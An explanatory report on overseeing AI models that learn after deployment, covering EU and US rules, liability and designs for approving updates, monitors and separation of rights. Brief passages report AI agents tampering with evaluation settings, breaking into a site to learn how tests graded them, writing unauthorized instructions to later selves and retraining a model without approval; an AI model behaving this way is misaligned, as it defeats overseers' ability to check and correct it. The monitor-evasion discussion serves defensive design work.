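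Another of CERRE's cases involves a change that is probably exempt. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of surgery, and System C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient's vital signs. System A's vendor recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. System C now receives different scores from those its maker tested it on, and its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The assessment of System A would not necessarily reveal this. Someone at the hospital would have to test the systems together.

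### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on the system
- makes a substantial modification
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these doesn't require any change to the weights. For example, a company becomes a provider when it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants.

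The European Union's Omnibus rewrote the rules for when an AI system gets a new provider. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer could therefore put such a clause in its terms and leave the new provider without help.

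Sometimes the developer of the underlying model makes the change. Khan and Saeed imagine a tool that sorts patients by urgency and runs on another company's model. That company retrains the model, and the tool begins to rank patients differently even though the people who run it did nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification and return to the last validated version during the reassessment. That works only if the model's developer still offers the old version, and OpenAI's schedule for shutting down GPT-4o shows that customers can't count on this. Khan and Saeed also warn that a buyer may have no way under its contract to get the documentation it needs, and recommend settling this before purchase.

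### A compute threshold for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further training by the original provider doesn't create a new model. The provider does have to keep the model's technical documentation up to date.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

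Small updates are extremely unlikely to reach this threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. Suppose the insurer's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each update uses 4,120 claims of 1,000 tokens each. Each update then processes about 4 million tokens, so the insurer would need about 1.2 million updates to reach a third of the original training compute.

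By contrast, a large loop that ran 1,750 cycles a year and processed 2 billion tokens in each would pass the same threshold in about 17 months, but only if regulators counted all the cycles as one modification.

Compute is easy to measure and gives small companies a clear answer. But it is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed, since even a tiny training run can weaken refusals.

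### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities while in use. The California definition partly accounts for this by also counting the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so many small updates could together push a model over the threshold. Most companies that adapt a smaller open-weight model will stay far below it.

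A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so they set the threshold themselves. The law does not expressly require them to add up the changes since the last report. A hundred updates could each fall below the threshold, even if the resulting model differed greatly from the one in the report.

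Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. An agent that retrained its company's model without approval, as in Irregular's experiment, would not trigger a report on this ground unless somebody was hurt.

New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to the California law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits happen even if the year's updates were small, so they could catch gradual change that never triggered a report, provided the auditor compares the current model with an old one.

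| Rule | What triggers a new duty | How it treats many small updates |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | A significant change outside the plan or its protocol | Tests against the original version; assessment of cumulative effects |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | No express rule for adding them up |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Another company's training exceeds a third of the original compute | Depends on whether separate runs count together |
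| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Left to the developer's own criteria |

### Duties without pass marks

A maker can have a clear legal duty to control changes without knowing what evidence would be enough to meet it. Afdideh and colleagues find that US and EU rules for medical AI leave four practical questions open: which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, what scores are acceptable, how to detect changes in the patient population, and what records would satisfy a regulator. Existing reporting systems are little help, because the FDA collects reports of adverse events and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one.

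Their own system, AEGIS, is one possible answer. It can approve a candidate model, approve it with conditions, refer it to clinicians or reject it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in service. In a test on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one retrained model detected 70.2 percent of cases. This was above the system's 66 percent threshold but 2.1 points below the first model, more than the 1.5-point drop allowed, so AEGIS referred it to clinicians. In another round, AEGIS approved the new model and raised an alarm about a problem with the one in service, which checking only the candidate would have missed.

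The researchers built most of these situations to try out the rules and chose the thresholds for illustration. A check on real data from two hospitals is stronger evidence. A statistical test distinguished one hospital's patients from the other's almost perfectly in batches of 100, and reliably crossed its warning threshold in batches of 500, with no false alarms. The test detects only a change in the patients, so it would miss a change in how their symptoms relate to the disease.

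### Who is liable when a model learns from its users

IMVARIA understands Fibresolve and controls its updates, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that knowledge and control can be separated when a model learns in use. If the model changes with each user, the users partly control how it behaves, but most know far less about it than its developer does.

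In his example, a developer effectively prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance salesperson uses the tool and unintentionally changes it until it illegally discriminates against clients.

**The seller** caused the last change and used the results. Clients dealt with the seller and may not know who made the software, so it makes sense to let them claim against the seller first. It is harder to justify leaving the whole cost with the seller, who did not intend to discriminate and probably could not test for it.

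**The software company** sold a tool that kept learning, knowing that its customers would use it for insurance, where discrimination is a familiar risk. If it also hosts the weights, it is the strongest candidate, because it can test each version, stop the learning and restore an earlier checkpoint. Its position is different if the seller runs the tool on an office computer, because the company may never see the later versions.

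The developer knows the model best, but its own version did not discriminate. Making it liable for everything others later teach the model would hold it responsible for training it cannot see. The case against the developer is stronger if it knew that ordinary use could weaken the model's safeguards and warned no one, or if it could have restricted what the model learned. It has little power to enforce such restrictions once it releases the weights.

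If the tool sets prices for health insurance, EU law treats that as a high-risk use. The seller could then, strangely, become the provider in place of the software company if the seller's everyday work counted as a substantial modification. The company would owe the seller documents and access for testing. This is a sensible attempt to pass on knowledge along with responsibility, but a small insurance office would struggle to use them. The Act also leaves room to argue that the seller was only using a product that the company had designed to learn, not modifying it.

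Wilf-Townsend, who already knew about Cursor's Tab, wrote in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does. Three months later, Cursor described training Composer, a much broader agent built on a general-purpose model, in the same way as Tab. Composer's training weakens the idea that live learning works only for narrow tools, but it does not separate knowledge from control, because Cursor trains one model for all its users. That separation is more likely with self-hosted agents, whose operators hold the weights and can retrain them with published software.

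A court would need to know when the discrimination began to divide the blame in the insurance example. An expert could test this by running the same applications through the developer's original model, the version the software company delivered and the version the seller was using. If the tool had overwritten its weights every night, clients could still prove discrimination from the seller's decisions, but they would find it much harder to prove whose training had caused it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but it does not expressly require them to keep the old weights.

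## Proposals for who should approve an update

Most business agents fall outside the laws on medical devices, high-risk systems and frontier models, so their operators have to decide who approves an update. Researchers have variously proposed that a person approve the agent's limits, each new checkpoint or the written rules it follows. These proposals give different results when an agent changes gradually.

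Suppose an online shop runs a support agent on an open-weight model on its own server. The agent answers complaints and may refund up to $200 per order to the card the customer paid with. Every night, a scheduled job trains a new adapter on the day's conversations that customers rated highly. At first, the agent gave refunds for 300 of the 1,000 complaints it received each week. After seven nights of training, it would give refunds for 450 of the same 1,000, and the shop's policy doesn't justify most of the extra ones. The 150 extra refunds average $40 each, so they would cost the shop $6,000 a week. The agent also requests access to a new payment tool that can transfer money to any bank account, because some customers' cards have expired.

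The agent's extra refunds came from its training data, not from an attack. Customers who get refunds give good ratings, so the data favored generosity, much as thumbs-up ratings favored flattery in GPT-4o. The agent already has permission to issue refunds, whereas the payment tool would give it a new permission.

### Fixed limits and changing weights

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which nobody would have to approve the nightly adapters. It is meant for robots that learn in the field, but most of it would also fit a support agent. A hash of the weights is out of date after the first update, so the operator instead approves a document that learning does not change, called a boundary contract. The contract states what the agent is for, what it must never do, how much authority and which capabilities it has, what kinds of memories it may keep,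 who may update it and how software logs its actions. The operator publishes a hash of the contract, which identifies the agent for as long as its limits stay the same.

The design treats changes in one of two ways:

- **Inside the contract,** the agent may learn, turn experiences into lasting memories and add skills without asking anyone. Software adds each change to a signed log.
- **Beyond the contract,** the agent needs a signed transaction called MODIFY, which only the operator's key can produce and which puts a new hash in a public log. This applies to new authority, new kinds of effects and a model from a different supplier.

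A program called a reference monitor enforces the contract. Before running any action the agent proposes, the monitor determines what the action would read, write, change or spend. If these effects fit the contract, the action runs and is logged. Otherwise the monitor blocks it. The monitor ignores the action's name, because a script called "tidy logs" might also issue a refund. It doesn't examine the weights or query the model about whether an action is acceptable, so retraining the model can't weaken it. The agent must not be able to edit the monitor.

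The contract requires a signature for a change of supplier but not for retraining, however much the retraining alters the agent's behavior. This distinction is questionable, because even an update that removed the agent's refusals could go into service with only a log entry. The operator would then be relying on the monitor to contain the result.

### Tests of the monitor and its alternatives

Qin and colleagues tested several monitors against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, such as by using misleading file paths or commands assembled only while the program ran. A monitor that checked only the names of actions, a common default in current agent software, missed 75 percent of the attempts. Searching for forbidden text missed 50 percent, and analyzing file paths in advance missed 25 percent. A monitor that traced what each action touched while it ran stopped all 32.

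When the researchers built the tracer, they already knew that some of these attacks had defeated the simpler monitors, which gave the tracer an advantage. The test also included only 32 attacks. Even if these were a random sample, a monitor that misses 9 percent of attacks would have about a 5 percent chance of stopping them all.

The design's main guarantee holds only if the monitor always identifies an action's effects correctly. A monitor can do this for a short list of well-defined commands, such as "refund this amount on this order", but Rice's theorem implies that no monitor can do it for every program an agent might write. The shop's agent could work with fixed commands, whereas a coding agent like Composer constantly writes and runs new programs. Qin and colleagues call such open-ended actions the central unsolved problem.

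They also tested whether an operator could replace the monitor by teaching the agent its limits. They taught a rule to three small open-weight models and tested them on new cases from a set of 14 scenarios. The models mostly became more cautious in general. In Mistral, the most favorable case, the rule led to the fewest violations but also blocked the most legitimate actions, and overall it did no better than a general reminder to be careful. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made reasonable choices with or without the rule, so their good behavior came from their developers' training, which the operator did not control.

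Testing an agent's behavior from outside also had limits. In another test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so the test could not have revealed that someone had swapped one model for the other. The questions were evidently too easy, and a statistical comparison of the two models' wording would have had a better chance of detecting a swap. A stronger argument is that any fixed set of questions tests only the behavior it covers, which is a good reason to have a monitor as well as tests. Qin and colleagues agree that training and testing remain useful.

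Qin and colleagues built AEROS, the only system they cite that implements the whole design, and the test results come from their own companion report. They disclose this and ask readers to take it into account, although their formal declaration lists no competing interests. The successful monitor is separate from AEROS, and they know of no experiment that follows a single agent through the whole process.

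### Refunds that stay within the limits

The monitor would allow all 450 refunds, because each is below $200 and goes to the customer's original card. The log would contain the data needed to notice the increase, but the contract doesn't require anyone to review it.

The shop could have included a weekly limit in the contract. Refunds originally cost about $12,000 a week and now cost $18,000, so a limit of $15,000 would stop the agent after 375 refunds. But the monitor could not distinguish justified refunds from unjustified ones. Once the agent reached the limit, even customers with broken kettles would have to wait, and a bad batch of kettles could use up the limit even if the agent had not changed. Qin and colleagues concede that an operator can write a contract with limits so strict that they prevent useful work or so loose that they rarely require a signature.

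Some harmful changes would not show up as unusual effects. A flattering reply, a false promise and a correct answer all have the same effect, which is that a customer receives a message. If the model had learned a customer's address in training and repeated it to someone else, the monitor would not detect the leak unless it checked the content of messages separately.

The design works well for the payment tool. Transfers to any bank account are a new kind of effect, so the monitor would refuse them until the owner signed a MODIFY. The result is less clear for a narrower tool that could only refund up to $200 to the original card. Qin and colleagues' definition requires a signature to extend the agent's list of capabilities, but elsewhere they let the agent add a skill freely if the skill's effects fit the contract. An operator would have to choose between these rules.

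### Authority that depends on current evidence

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Shajari, an independent researcher in Canada, proposes that an agent's permissions should shrink when the evidence for them no longer applies. Software calculates the agent's current authority as

authority now = F(A, X, E, C, P)

where F stands for the calculation and the five inputs are:

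- A, the ceiling, which is the most the owner would ever allow. In the shop it includes refunds of up to $200.
- X, the current state. It covers the agent itself, including its adapters and memory, the services it depends on, outside conditions, the people supervising it and its recent behavior.
- E, the evidence that is both valid and applicable to the current state.
- C, the claims this evidence supports, such as "the agent follows the refund policy".
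- P, the policy, which determines how much authority those claims justify.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence matters most for an agent that keeps learning. A test report on Monday's adapter is still genuine on Friday, but it may say little about Friday's adapter. After a learning step that matters, the software therefore calculates the agent's authority again instead of assuming that the same agent keeps the same permissions. Shajari describes three possible responses, which an operator can combine:

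- The agent loses important permissions until it passes new tests. The shop's agent could propose refunds, but staff would have to approve them.
- The agent keeps only the permissions whose evidence still applies. It might go on answering questions about deliveries but lose the right to give refunds.
- The agent keeps its permissions because the old evidence explicitly covers this kind of learning.

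Each change of authority also gets a new version number. If the agent places a refund in a queue and then loses the right to give refunds, the payment software rejects the queued refund because it carries the old number.

The bank-transfer tool is above the shop's ceiling, so only the owner could unlock it, by raising the ceiling. If she had put small transfers under the ceiling but withheld them until the agent passed certain tests, the software could grant the permission automatically when the results arrived. This is convenient, but the owner should write the ceiling as carefully as if she were granting everything under it.

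### Who decides that a learning step matters

In Shajari's design, software uses a list of declared dependencies to determine whether a change is relevant. If the list ties the refund tests to a particular adapter, every new adapter triggers a new calculation. If it ties them only to the base model, the software would ignore a new adapter, even a harmful one, just as it correctly ignored a change to the dashboard's color theme in Shajari's test.

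Whoever writes the list and the policy therefore makes the real decision, and the agent must not be able to edit the list. In a small shop, the writer might be the vendor of a ready-made profile for support agents, who has never seen the shop's refund rules. Shajari acknowledges that automatic checks cannot establish that the list is complete, and that finding unknown changes remains a research problem.

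The owner could also declare the refund rate as a behavior to watch. With about 143 complaints a day and a 30 percent refund rate, chance alone would typically move the daily rate by about 4 percentage points. A sensible rule would therefore measure the rate over a longer period, and Shajari also warns against treating a single anomaly as proof of failure. But if the rule measured the rate over a full week, the owner would notice an increase only after paying for many of the refunds.

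Shajari tested the design on a simulated trading agent. When the market moved into conditions that the agent's evidence did not cover, the software cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and removed its right to trade live. It restored both when the market returned to normal. In another test, Shajari applied a cautious policy and a more tolerant one to the same evidence, and the tolerant policy allowed live orders of up to $5,000. How much authority an agent should have therefore depends on both the evidence and how much risk someone decides is acceptable.

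In the test closest to a weight update, replacing the trading agent's model also reduced the agent's authority. None of the tests involved learning, and Shajari did not test whether bad behavior would reduce an agent's authority. The tests show that the software follows its rules, which is useful, but they don't show whether the rules are good. Recalculating authority took about four millionths of a second in a related setup, so the main burden for the shop would be testing a new adapter every night.

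Shajari also describes a similar design called Earned Authority, in which a permission can lapse because the agent has changed too much since receiving it. The shop could apply this by having the agent decide a fixed set of old complaints again, and withdrawing its permission to give refunds once more than 5 percent of the decisions had changed. This would detect the gradual drift without anyone predicting its direction.

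### A person for every checkpoint

The simplest proposal is for a person to approve every update, as Fan and colleagues recommend for models that rewrite themselves. If each review takes an hour, reviewing the shop's nightly adapters would take seven hours a week, which is a lot for a small business but possible. A loop like Composer's would need about 34 reviews a week.

Even a careful reviewer could miss the problem with the refunds. Suppose the manager replays the same 1,000 complaints through each new adapter and compares the results with those from the previous night's adapter. An increase of 150 refunds over seven nights is about 21 a night, or 2 percent of decisions, and she might reasonably accept that seven times. If she also compared each adapter with the original, she would see 21 extra refunds on Tuesday, 43 on Wednesday and 64 on Thursday.

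She can also judge whether the shop should pay for the extra refunds, which the software can't do. Some might be good business, because a customer who gets $40 back may keep shopping there for years. The tests can only count the refunds, so her review should include a sample of the decisions that changed.

The shop could also train the adapter once a week. Each review would then cover a larger and more visible change, but learning would be slower. Weekly training is harder for a loop like Cursor's, which depends on frequent releases.

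Approving an adapter should not also give the agent access to the payment tool. If an engineer puts both in one release, the manager may see good test results for the adapter and overlook the new permission. The two requests need separate signatures, preferably from different people, since the person who judges customer service may not be responsible for the bank account.

### Automatic approval for small changes

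Qin and colleagues worry that an operator who has to sign too often will stop paying attention. They suggest a lighter signature for routine extensions of authority within limits that the operator has already approved. An operator could apply the same idea to weight updates, much as the FDA lets makers declare some changes in advance. The shop might use these tiers:

- **Automatic:** The adapter passes its tests and changes at most 5 percent of replayed refund decisions compared with the last version a person approved.
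- **One reviewer:** The adapter changes more than 5 percent of those decisions, or a test gives an unclear result.
- **Two reviewers:** Someone wants to change the reward, the tests, the refund limit, the list of tools or the tiers themselves.

In the shop's case, the first two adapters would pass automatically. The third would bring the total to 64 changed decisions in 1,000 and require a review. If the manager rejected it, the agent would stay on the second adapter, which gives 43 extra refunds and costs about $1,700 a week instead of $6,000. The payment tool would go to two reviewers from the start.

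If she approved the third adapter, the count would restart, and the sixth adapter would trigger the next review. By then the agent would give about 129 more refunds than at the start, but only 64 more than the version she last approved. The review should show both numbers. She would have two reviews a week instead of seven.

If the 5 percent limit applied to each night separately, all seven adapters would pass. The engineer who proposes an update should not choose its tier.

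Tiers save the most time when the automatic tests are good, but a mistake can go unnoticed for longest when only those tests check an update. The shop's refund test would pass an adapter that gave the same refunds but had begun to insult customers. The manager should therefore also review a random sample of automatically approved adapters. Reviewing one in ten would add less than one review a week.

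### Keeping important rules in text

In their series on continual learning, Subramani and Arike favor memories that people can read and edit. They tentatively propose that an agent make safety-critical updates in text, while other learning could go into the weights. For the text updates, they suggest developing prompt optimization, in which software repeatedly revises an agent's written instructions and keeps the versions that work better.

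For the shop, this would mean putting the refund policy in a file. After a week, the agent might propose a new line: "Refund late deliveries if the customer complains twice." The manager could read it in a few seconds, understand exactly what it would change and reject it, without needing a replay, a statistical test or any knowledge of neural networks.

Weight updates can still change how the agent handles refunds, though. If the nightly job keeps training on highly rated conversations, the agent may become more generous regardless of the policy in the file. The shop could remove refund decisions from the training data, but training on related conversations might still have the same effect. The shop could also test the agent with different versions of the file. If a stricter policy no longer reduces refunds, the agent has stopped following the file.

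Subramani and Arike doubt that agents can compete if they learn only in text. Language models seem to be poor at handling many interconnected details in their working text, which limits how many new insights they can use unless those insights enter the weights. A developer who insisted on text might therefore lose customers to one who didn't. This objection is serious for an agent that has to learn a complex skill such as research, but weaker for a refund policy that fits on two pages. The shop could keep its rules in text and still let the agent learn how to diagnose a faulty kettle through weight updates.

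Text that an agent saves and relies on later also needs approval. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training wrote unauthorized instructions into summaries they later relied on. An agent's permission to use a payment tool should be stored outside such text, in a setting the agent cannot edit.

| Design | What a person approves | Extra refunds | Bank-transfer tool |
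|---|---|---|---|
| Governable individuals | The agent's limits | Allowed, unless a total limit stops them | Refused until the owner signs |
| Assurance-conditioned authorization | The ceiling, the policy and the list of dependencies | May reduce the agent's authority, if someone declared the dependency | Refused above the ceiling |
| Approval of every checkpoint | Each adapter | Visible in a comparison with the original | Needs a separate decision |
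| Tiers | Larger or accumulated changes | Sent to a person on the third night | Sent to two people |
| Rules in text | Each new rule | Visible if the agent writes the rule down | Needs a separate decision |

An operator could combine several of these designs. For example, the shop could use a signed contract for its outer limits, tiers for its adapters and a text file for its refund policy.

### Dividing the rights to train, test, sign and deploy

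All of these designs fail if the agent can change the software that enforces them. The shop could put the controls that Irregular recommends into practice by giving each right to a different person or computer account:

| Right | Who holds it | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Select training data | A program the owner approved | Choose which of its conversations count |
| Train | A scheduled job with its own account | Start the job or change its settings |
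| Test | A separate computer | See the hidden complaints or edit the scores |
| Sign | The manager, with a key on a device she carries | Use the key |
| Deploy | Loading software that checks the signature | Write to the folder with the live weights |
| Grant new tools | The owner | Change its own permissions |

The agent needs none of these rights to answer complaints. It can still request an update or a tool, and a written request gives the owner something to examine.

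The tests need as much protection as the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how an evaluation graded them. Five agents changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's own computers, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes. An approver who looks only at the final scores could not detect such a change, so the testing computer should report a hash of its own settings with every result.

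A small shop may want a second AI agent to test updates. If both agents load the same checkpoint, as in Irregular's experiment, each update also changes the tester. An adapter that makes the support agent more generous could make the tester more tolerant of generosity. The tester should at least run on a fixed older checkpoint, and preferably on a different model.

A business with two employees can't give every role to a different person. It can still keep the most important separation, in which the engineer prepares an update and the owner approves it using tests the engineer cannot change. But the engineer probably also administers the server, and an administrator can usually replace the tests, the loading software and the list of trusted keys. Storing copies of the log with an outside company would at least expose later changes to the log.

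### When the operator owns the weights

These controls protect the shop's owner from her agent and, to some extent, from her engineer, but they don't protect anyone from the owner, who holds the operator's key, writes the policy and can delete the monitor. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all trust in their design depends on the operator's key and attention, and they leave open who should govern the operator.

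The provider of a closed model can check updates to it, but owners of open-weight models face no such check. The UK AI Security Institute warns that they can remove safeguards quickly and cheaply. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

Developers can make this harder by filtering dangerous material out of the original training data. Casper says filtering makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering, but that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. That may discourage a casual user, but it would not stop an owner who can run a training job every night.

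Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A similar approach could work for approving updates. The shop owns its model but needs a payment company to move money. That company can limit daily refunds, refuse to connect the bank-transfer tool without a signed approval, and cancel the agent's access if something goes wrong. A limit enforced on the payment company's computers keeps working even if the shop's owner deletes her monitor.

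Shajari's design allows for this, because the policy can include rules from a resource's owner, and the owner's own system can enforce them. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover losses from an agent whose operator can't show who approved its updates. Qin and colleagues expect insurers and regulators to ask which agent acted and under what authority, and note that vehicle regulators already require a signed process for software updates in cars.

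Outside companies would still have trouble checking which weights the shop is using. The owner could show the payment company a valid approval for adapter 2 while running adapter 7. Trusted hardware would make this harder but not impossible. The payment company can therefore more easily control what the agent does with money than how the shop trains it.

It also has no influence over people who don't use its services. Someone who retrains a model on a home computer to write threatening messages doesn't need a payment company and may never ask for insurance. An email provider or social network might block the messages later, but neither would have had a chance to refuse the update.
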